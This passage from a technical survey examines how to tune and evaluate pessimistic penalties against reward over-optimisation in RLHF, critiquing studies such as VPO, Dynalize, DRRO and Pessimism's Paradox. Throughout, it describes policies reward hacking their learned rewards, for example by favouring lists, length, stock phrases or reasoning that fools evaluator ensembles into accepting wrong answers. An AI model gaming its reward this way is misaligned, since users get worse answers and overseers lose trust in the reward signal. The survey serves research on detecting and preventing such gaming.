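For ensembles, Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well and suggested that λ may not need tuning. Their final win rates against single reward models support this. Across eight combinations of optimiser, reward-model size and label noise, the variance rule with λ = 0.5 beat the minimum rule, which has no weight to tune, by an average of one point. Its results ranged from 0.1 points behind to 2.6 points ahead. Some of that small average lead may come from the search for λ, because the gold model that guided the choice of λ also supplied the final scores.

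Liu and colleagues used a tuned weight of η = 0.005 for both of their RPO models. For an averaged loss like theirs, the simple 1/√N rule gives 0.004 for the Mistral model's 60,000 comparisons and 0.012 for the Gemma model's 7,000. The tuned weight is close to the rule's value for Mistral but less than half its value for Gemma. The coefficient of the imitation loss is ηβ, and β was 0.01 for the Mistral model and 0.05 for the Gemma model, so the same η gave the imitation loss five times as much weight for Gemma.

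### What to score the policies on

The learned reward is always available, but it cannot choose the weight. Suppose training maximises J − λU, where J is the policy's value under the learned reward and U is its average uncertainty. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and the policies they produce. Each policy is the best one at its own weight, so

J₁ − λ₁U₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁U₂ and J₂ − λ₂U₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂U₁.

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(U₁ − U₂) ≥ 0, so U₁ ≥ U₂. The first inequality then gives J₁ ≥ J₂. A heavier penalty therefore cannot raise the learned value, even if it improves the responses, and a search that ranks weights by learned value will favour the smallest weight on the grid. The same argument applies to a value penalty, since J*(r̂) can only fall as α rises.

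Scoring each weight by its loss on held-out comparisons needs no new labels, but it tests the reward model only on the kinds of responses that raters compared, while the penalty is mainly needed for other kinds. In the earlier example, raters preferred answer a to answer b in eight of ten comparisons and never saw c. If 80% is also the true rate, and the calibration policy gives a and b equally often, the expected held-out loss per comparison is 0.500 with no penalty, 0.503 at α = 1 and 0.555 at α = 10. A search that minimises this loss would choose no penalty, and nothing would then stop the policy from giving c most of the time.

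Coste and colleagues saw a similar problem. Among five reward models trained on the same data, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were.

A gold reward avoids this difficulty in research, but a team working from human comparisons doesn't have one, and would train on it directly if it did. The team can instead have a large model label the comparisons, tune the weight using that model as the gold reward, and then use the same weight with the human data. This works only to the extent that reward models trained on the two sets of labels make similar errors.

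Language-model judges are the usual compromise. The judge must not share the faults of the training labels, but the one in VPO's experiment with new judgements during training probably did. PaLM 2-XS chose the better of two new responses throughout training and also judged the resulting policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would have done well in both training and evaluation. The judge's instructions also affect which weight is chosen. Gupta and colleagues tuned their summarisation methods with a judge told to favour very short summaries, which steers the search toward weights that produce them.

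Human ratings are the most direct test, but their cost limits how many weights can be tested. With 400 comparisons per policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, just enough to tell 55% from an even split. Testing five weights would take 2,000 comparisons. The same raters could instead label 2,000 more training pairs, possibly including the unfamiliar responses that make the penalty necessary. A sensible way to reduce the cost is to eliminate the clearly bad weights with a language-model judge and use human raters only for the two or three that remain.

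### Trials that stop too early

A penalty restrains the policy from the first step, but its benefit appears only once an unpenalised policy would have started to get worse. Short trials therefore tend to favour weights that are too small.

Suppose the true gain follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Let a weak penalty give a = 1 and b = 0.1, and a strong one a = 0.8 and b = 0.04. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

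| d | Gain with the weak penalty | Gain with the strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Stopping a trial at d = 2 leads to choosing the weak penalty. If the final run continues to d = 10, that choice eliminates the whole gain.

This mistake is easy to make in real runs. In the PURM experiments, the ordinary reward model's win rate rose until step 640, so trials of 500 steps would have shown no decline to prevent. DPO's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only after about 1,000 of 3,000 steps. The step at which the decline starts also depends on the size of the models. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 PPO steps, but they extended training to 6,000 with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters because the policy changed so slowly. The advantage of ensembles over single reward models was clearer in the longer runs.

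Engineers should first do one long run without the penalty, find where quality starts to fall, and run every trial well past that point. If quality never falls, the trials can show the penalty's drawbacks but not whether it prevents a decline. Engineers should also compare policies at similar KL divergences as well as at the same training step, since a heavy penalty may simply slow the policy's change.

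Testing a penalty weight with best-of-n sampling requires no policy training, but it cannot apply as much optimisation pressure and can still take a lot of compute. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, n = 12,500 corresponded to a KL divergence of 8.4, while PPO runs often went far beyond that. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

### Carrying a weight to another setting

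Preliminary runs save the most compute when they use a smaller model or less data, but a weight that works well in the small run may not work well in the large one. The amount of data is the easiest difference to correct for. If a weight of 0.013 works best with an averaged loss on 6,000 comparisons, the √N rule gives an estimate of 0.013/√10, or about 0.004, for 60,000.

Changes in the reward's scale are also easy to correct for. Engineers can measure the spread of a new reward model's scores on a fixed set of responses and rescale λ before any policy training.

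For other changes, such as noisier labels, no formula gives the new penalty weight. Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave each method the highest final gold reward. With clean labels, 0.01 was best for single reward models and for all three ensemble rules. When they reversed a quarter of the labels, the best coefficient for the ensemble mean rose to 0.1, while the others stayed at 0.01. Tuning the mean rule on clean, machine-made labels would therefore have produced too weak a penalty for noisy ones.

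The safest use of small runs is to rule out most of the range of weights. Two or three weights around the scaled value can then be tested in full-size runs. If the best of them is the highest or lowest tested, the scaling was probably wrong.

### Baselines with less tuning

Researchers often tune a new method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Sun and colleagues tried three values of PURM's λ but copied the coefficient for the ensemble's variance rule, 0.5, from Coste and colleagues. That value came from work with much smaller reward models, whose scores may have had a different scale. The variance rule peaked about seven points below PURM. Tuning its coefficient might have narrowed that gap, though even the minimum rule, which has no coefficient, was more than four points behind PURM.

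VPO's largest chat experiment has a similar weakness. It used the optimistic form of the method, in which the value term is a bonus. Cen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts and took DPO's scores and the best settings from an earlier paper. For VPO, they tried two ways of ranking new responses and reported the better checkpoint. VPO's highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.5%, compared with 22.2% for DPO. With 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so choosing between two procedures could easily produce a 0.3-point lead. After the third round, both methods scored 22.2%.

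Even a careful comparison can favour the method with more settings. VPO with α = 0 is DPO, so a grid over α and β includes every setting in DPO's grid over β, and its best score can't be lower. If the penalty does nothing and each score has an independent error with a standard error of 1.4 points, the best of sixteen VPO runs will beat the best of four DPO runs by about one point on average. Giving DPO sixteen runs as well, with a finer grid or more seeds, removes most of this advantage, and testing the two winners on fresh data removes the rest.

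### The luckiest of several scores

The optimizer's curse applies to the search for a weight just as it does to the search for a response. VPO's test set has 1,172 questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/1,172) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

If four weights are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be 1.5 points too high on average. With ten weights, the excess is 2.2 points. In practice, all the policies answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. If half the error variance is shared, the excess for four weights falls to one point. Choosing the best checkpoint as well as the best weight increases the excess further.

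Choosing the weight on validation data and reporting results on test data removes this bias from the reported score, and Cen and colleagues state that they did so. The choice can still be unreliable, because the standard error on a validation set of 300 questions is 2.8 points. The weight that scores highest may be little better than one picked at random from the better half of the grid.

Engineers can compare two policies more precisely by giving both the same questions and looking only at those that exactly one policy answers correctly. If the policies are equally accurate and just one of them is right on 10% of 1,172 questions, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error would be 2.0 points if each policy had answered a separate set of questions.

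Adding more questions doesn't reduce variation between training runs. If repeating a run with a new seed typically changes accuracy by two points, a single run's score has a total standard error of about 2.5 points, and averaging three runs lowers it to 1.8. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO comparison over three seeds but used one seed for the other PPO curves because they had seen little variation. Liu and colleagues list one seed for each RPO model.

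When several neighbouring weights score about equally well, a weight from the middle of the group is a better choice than the one with the highest score. If the trials were short, there is a case for being more cautious and taking the largest weight whose score is within one standard error of the best, because short trials tend to favour weak penalties.

### Weights that change during training

A weight need not stay fixed. In one of VPO's experiments with new judgements, Cen and colleagues reduced it at every step according to

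α/√(1 + steps).

The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value after 99 steps. When training ends at step 5,000, it has fallen by a factor of 71, so a starting value of 0.1 has become 0.0014. They report that the win rate fluctuated more during training with a starting value of 0.1 than with 0.01, but that the larger value did better against online DPO at the end.

This schedule makes sense when data keep arriving. If each step adds the same number of comparisons, their total, N, grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the schedule matches the 1/√N rule for an averaged loss. With a fixed data set, N doesn't change during training, and the schedule would shrink a pessimistic penalty towards zero just as over-optimisation sets in.

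An *adaptive coefficient* responds to measurements instead of following a timetable. With a KL penalty, for example, engineers can set a target divergence, raise β whenever the policy moves past it and lower β when the policy falls short. A value penalty could work in a similar way. Choose a tolerance δ for how much worse the penalised reward model may fit the comparisons than the best-fitting one does, and after each update set

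log α ← log α + c·(δ − excess loss),

where c is a small step size. If the reward model has given up less fit than allowed, α rises, and if it has given up more, α falls. In the earlier example with two responses, a tolerance of about three points leads to α ≈ 10 for 100 comparisons and α ≈ 100 for 10,000, so the rule finds the √N scaling by itself. Someone still has to choose δ, and for a neural network the best possible fit is known only roughly.

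Even with a fixed weight, the size of the penalty changes as the policy changes. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance among their ensemble's scores during PPO training with noisy labels. The variance grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean score, but grew by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty discouraged the policy from entering regions where the penalty would have become large, so the amount subtracted at the end of training is a poor measure of how much the penalty changed the result.

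### Evolving penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the weight fixed and change the penalties. Their method, Dynalize, maintains a list of written descriptions of bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, such as asking several questions at once. The training reward is

r_RM(x, y) − λ·Σ h_j(x, y),

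where r_RM is the learned reward and h_j is 1 if a response shows habit j and 0 otherwise. A language model acting as judge decides each h_j.

Every five training steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for flaws that training is reinforcing, and can propose one new penalty. A separate check rejects proposals that repeat an existing penalty. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses still shows the habit it targets. This process runs in the background without delaying policy training.

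Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling conversations and short stories, training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each. They measured quality with two external benchmarks that a language model scores, MindEval (from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (from 0 to 100).

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
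| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone clearly over-optimised it. The learned score kept rising and ended higher than Dynalize's on both tasks, while benchmark quality fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". Dynalize raised the peak in benchmark quality and greatly reduced the decline, but did not quite eliminate it. The model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmarks, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found Dynalize's final lead to be at least as large.

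The weight λ was 0.5 on both tasks, and Baldo and colleagues report no search over it. The two reward models used very different scales. Near the end of unpenalised training, the average score was 1.0 for counselling and 12.2 for stories. By that point, the average unpenalised counselling reply showed more than four of the listed habits, which would lower its score by over two points if all the penalties were active. That is a large reduction, given that the two methods' average learned scores for counselling ended only 0.08 points apart. The same λ may have been a much milder penalty for stories.

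The length of the list also affects the strength of the penalty, and the effective weight on a particular habit depends partly on how many of the proposing model's entries describe it. Despite the check for duplicates, at least five of the twenty counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. A reply that lectures the patient could trigger all five and lose 2.5 points, while a reply with one unrelated fault loses 0.5.

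Dynalize penalises faults that have already appeared and that a language model can recognise, so it is not a form of pessimism. A value penalty acts before anyone has seen the fault. The two could be combined, but the experiments include no comparison between them.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. A penalty weight tuned against one reward model may therefore fail on its replacement, even when the two look equally accurate. Retraining the reward model is thus a reason to repeat the trials.

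### What to disclose about tuning

Readers can judge a tuned weight only if they know how the search went. A useful report would give:

- **The exact loss.** This includes whether the code sums or averages over comparisons, the batch size, the value of β and whether the stated coefficient already contains it.
- **Every weight tried, with its score.** The score at zero shows what the penalty adds, and the scores on either side of the chosen weight show how much precision matters.
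- **The length and size of the trials.** Readers need to know whether the unpenalised policy had begun to get worse by the end, and how the model and data differed from those of the final runs.
- **The selection score.** The report should name the judge or benchmark and say whether the same prompts also supplied the final results.
- **The number of seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.** Reporting the best checkpoint hides any later decline, so the full training curve should accompany it.
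- **The search given to each baseline.** The number of runs matters as much as the range, and settings copied from another paper should be marked as such.

Most of this fits in a small table. For VPO on ARC-Challenge, the table would still lack the form of the loss in the code, the β used with α = 1, and the scores at the other weights. With those, another team could convert the chosen weight to its own data and see how much a poorly chosen weight would lower the score.

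## When a pessimistic penalty fails to protect

Even a well-tuned pessimistic penalty offers no protection against an error that every plausible reward model makes, because it lowers only the scores that the data leave uncertain. It can also lower the scores of good responses just because they are rare in the data. One 2026 experiment suggests that caution in offline training may make later online training more vulnerable. The theorems behind pessimistic methods rest on assumptions that human comparisons often violate.

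### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far ensembles of reward models can be trusted. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

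Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They disagreed much more on the outputs of trained policies, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. With best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, they beat the supervised policy in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model scored these comparisons.

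Neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. In the comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers, which lowers the risk of mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles understate uncertainty far from the training data because their members extrapolate in the same way.

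Those reward models are small and old, but evaluators from different developers failed similarly in a newer test. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The four evaluators were the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong.

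Averaging log-probabilities is already somewhat pessimistic, since one confident "No" lowers the reward sharply. The experiment did not include an explicit penalty for disagreement, but when most evaluators make the same mistake, there is little disagreement to penalise. More accurate evaluators may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if the models are more accurate.

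The algebra shows why disagreement is the wrong signal here. Following Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, suppose the error of each of J reward models is a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

With five models and both variances equal to 1, the average score's error has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. Reducing Var(u) to 0.01 lowers the expected disagreement to 0.008 but the error variance only to 1.002. Judged by its disagreement, the ensemble appears a hundred times more certain, although it is hardly more accurate.

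If every reward model overrates long answers by one point, no method that uses only their scores can correct the error, because the scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better. Adding models does not help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as more independently trained reward models are averaged, a policy trained on the average approaches the quality of one trained on their shared mean reward. The policy therefore inherits any bias in that mean.

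Afrin and Shihab also tested several ensemble rules on mathematics problems, using five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers. The uncertainty penalty and the minimum each picked a correct answer for 13 of 120 questions, the plain average for 12, and the best single model for 9. The test is too small to rank the rules, since the policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, but it gives no sign that pessimism improves much on averaging.

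Information from outside the ensemble does help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable. Even 1% prevented most of the collapse. This is encouraging, but it requires tasks with known answers.

### Wrong labels and the value penalty

One advantage of a value penalty over an ensemble is that its opponent can choose any reward in the model class, not just an average of five trained models. In the assistant task, the ensemble members all wrongly favoured lists, but the comparisons did not clearly support that preference. An opponent could therefore lower the scores of lists with little loss of fit. PET's success in reducing its reward model's bias towards length is consistent with this.

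The advantage disappears when the labels are wrong. In the VPO game of Cen and colleagues, the opponent still incurs a loss for every comparison it fails to fit, including those the rater got wrong. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but raters choose the long one 80% of the time. Suppose also that the policy always gives long answers and the calibration policy always gives short ones. As in the earlier example with one pair of responses, the penalty then lowers the predicted win rate of the long answer by α/N.

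With 10,000 comparisons and α = √N = 100, the long answer's predicted win rate falls only to 79%, which leaves it an undeserved lead of 1.32 points. Removing that lead would take α = 3,000, which would also erase a genuine preference with the same support. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the problem slightly worse. With a million comparisons and α = 1,000, the predicted win rate is 79.9%.

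The error has to be fixed in the data. For instance, if raters compared only answers of equal length, their preference for longer answers could no longer affect the labels. The data would then contain no evidence about length, and a pessimistic method can detect missing evidence but not a consistent error.

### Good responses that are rare in the data

The opposite failure is rejecting a probably better response because too few comparisons support it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual worst-case criterion causes this failure, and they replace worst-case value with worst-case regret. A policy's regret is how much more the best policy would have earned under the same reward.

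Suppose a common answer makes up 90% of the data and has a learned score of 0, while a rare answer makes up the other 10% and has a learned score of 1. A reward is plausible if its average absolute difference from the learned scores, weighted by how often each answer appears in the data, is at most 0.2. Because the rare answer has a weight of only 0.1, its score could be wrong by up to 2 points, so its true reward could lie anywhere from −1 to 3.

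Let p be the probability that the policy gives the rare answer. From the formulas that Wang and colleagues derive,

worst-case value = p − 0.2·max{ p/0.1, (1 − p)/0.9 }, and

worst-case regret = max{ 3(1 − p), p }.

The worst-case value is highest at p = 0.1, so that criterion simply reproduces the mix in the data. The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.75. If the common answer is truly worth 0, the two policies compare as follows:

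| True reward of the rare answer | Value at p = 0.1 | Regret at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.75 | Regret at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 (the learned score) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Measuring value relative to a fixed baseline, as VPO does, would not change the cautious choice here. If the baseline has the same 90–10 mix as the data, the highest worst-case advantage over it is zero, which again occurs at p = 0.1.

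Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. That is reasonable when the rare answer is an unusual but possibly better explanation. It is much less reasonable when the rare answer might be dangerous medical advice, where most people would give up a large gain to avoid a smaller harm.

Unlike this example, the training algorithm ignores how often each response appears in the data. Instead, it gives each prompt its own limit on the total error in its scores. In the final version, this limit grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy on that prompt. The resulting method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), adds a *bonus* to responses that have a high learned score but a low probability under the current policy. This spreads probability over several high-scoring responses, but an overrated response that the policy seldom gives can also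 receive the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on assistant prompts. The learned reward agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. These are the highest gains in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Highest gold-reward gain |
|---|---|
| DRRO, bonus shared among responses, with a budget that grows with the KL divergence | 1.43 |
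| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 1.00 |
| BSPO | 0.96 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The worst-case value method did worse than training with no protection, which is consistent with over-pessimism. However, both robust methods received the same information about the size of the possible error. With an error budget of zero, the worst-case value method becomes ordinary training on the learned reward, so its score of 0.79 shows that the budget was too large for it. A smaller budget might have closed much of the gap. The ensemble mean, which is not pessimistic, also scored below PPO, so something other than pessimism must explain part of the pattern.

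The worst-case value method in this test is also a crude form of pessimism, because for each prompt it subtracts a multiple of the probability of the policy's most likely response, regardless of how well the data support that response. The experiment did not include VPO, RPO or PET. DRRO's lead depends on how it assigns the bonus, since the version that gave the whole bonus to one response scored slightly below PPO. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings with the gold model, which may have inflated the final scores.

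They prove that their criterion gives at least as much true value as the worst-case value criterion when the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. But over-optimisation is damaging mainly when the ranking is wrong, so the theorem supports the claim that the worst-case criterion is too cautious more than the claim that their own criterion protects better.

### Caution before online training

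Offline training is often followed by a second stage in which the policy learns from responses it generates itself. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, the strength of the pull toward the reference policy: 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379.

In the online stage, each of the three policies trained on mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on UltraFeedback, and true quality was accuracy, the share of final answers that were correct. To measure damage, the paper divides the learned reward and the accuracy by the absolute values of their starting points, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and sums the positive differences over training. The damage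 was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The paper reports one result for each of three values of β, with no repeated runs. If β had no effect, the three results would still be in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the reported rank correlation of 1.0 means little. β also set the strength of a penalty during the online stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline caution.

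A more serious problem with the damage measure is that its ranking of the three runs may reflect where their accuracy happened to start. The difference was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, it reached about −3 million. The formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so measured accuracy that began at zero and later reached about 36% would produce a figure of that size.

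The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. The paper argues that a higher β makes responses less varied, which leaves the policy in a narrow region where the reward models disagree and training can exploit them. But entropy, a standard measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three DPO policies. The appendix also proves that, for a fixed reward, entropy never falls as β increases, which contradicts the main text.

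*Pessimism's Paradox* varied only the pull toward the reference policy and did not include a value penalty, so it provides no direct evidence about value penalties. The concern could still apply to a value penalty calibrated to that policy, because such a penalty exerts a similar pull.

Its online stage also collected no new human judgements, so nothing corrected the reward models' errors. A team that collects new judgements can turn the value penalty into a bonus, as Cen and colleagues do, but that would be risky if the second stage only optimises the old reward model for longer.

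### When the theorems' assumptions fail

Guarantees for pessimistic methods assume that the true reward is among those the method treats as plausible. For VPO, this means the model class must contain the true reward and the raters' choices must follow from it. The regret bounds of Wang and colleagues also require the true reward to lie in the plausible set.

Methods based on uncertainty estimates make the assumption in another form. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, restrict policy changes more tightly where an ensemble's scores vary more. They prove that this restriction is less likely to leave the policy worse than it started than one that ignores the variance. They assume that each score is the true reward plus independent, zero-mean normal noise. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that large reward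 errors occur only where models or annotators disagree. Both assumptions fail when the models and annotators share a bias towards longer responses.

Part of the guarantee survives if the violation is small. Suppose the margin Γ bounds the reward error at every response except for an unrecognised part of at most b. The earlier bound then becomes

loss ≤ 2·E[Γ(x, y)] + 2b, with responses drawn from the comparator.

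Collecting more comparisons of the same kind shrinks Γ but not b. The limit b must also cover the error on the responses the trained policy gives, and training pushes the policy towards responses where that error is largest. So b can be large even when the average error on the comparison data is small.

The bound for a value penalty can become looser as data accumulate. It limits the overestimate of the policy's value to the difference in loss between the true reward and the fitted reward, divided by α. In the example with long answers, the true reward's loss on 10,000 comparisons is about 1,920 points higher than the fitted reward's. With α = 100, the bound is 19 points, although the actual overestimate is only 1.32. With a million comparisons and α = 1,000, the bound is about 193 points, which is still valid but too loose to offer any protection.

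Losing coverage of the best policy is less damaging, because the bounds for pessimistic methods apply to every comparator policy at once. Suppose the best policy is worth 3 points more than the reference policy, but the data cover it so poorly that the learner is only guaranteed to come within 10 points of it. Another policy is worth 1 point more than the reference policy, and the learner is guaranteed to come within 0.2 points of that one. The learner is then guaranteed to gain at least 0.8 of the possible 3 points. If the data cover only the reference policy well, the learner is only guaranteed not to end up much worse than that policy. VPO's theorem guarantees less than this, since it also needs coverage of the trained policy.

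When the labels are also wrong, a penalised policy can end up worse than it started. If long answers were slightly worse than short ones but raters chose them 80% of the time, the policy would still shift toward long answers, and its quality would fall.
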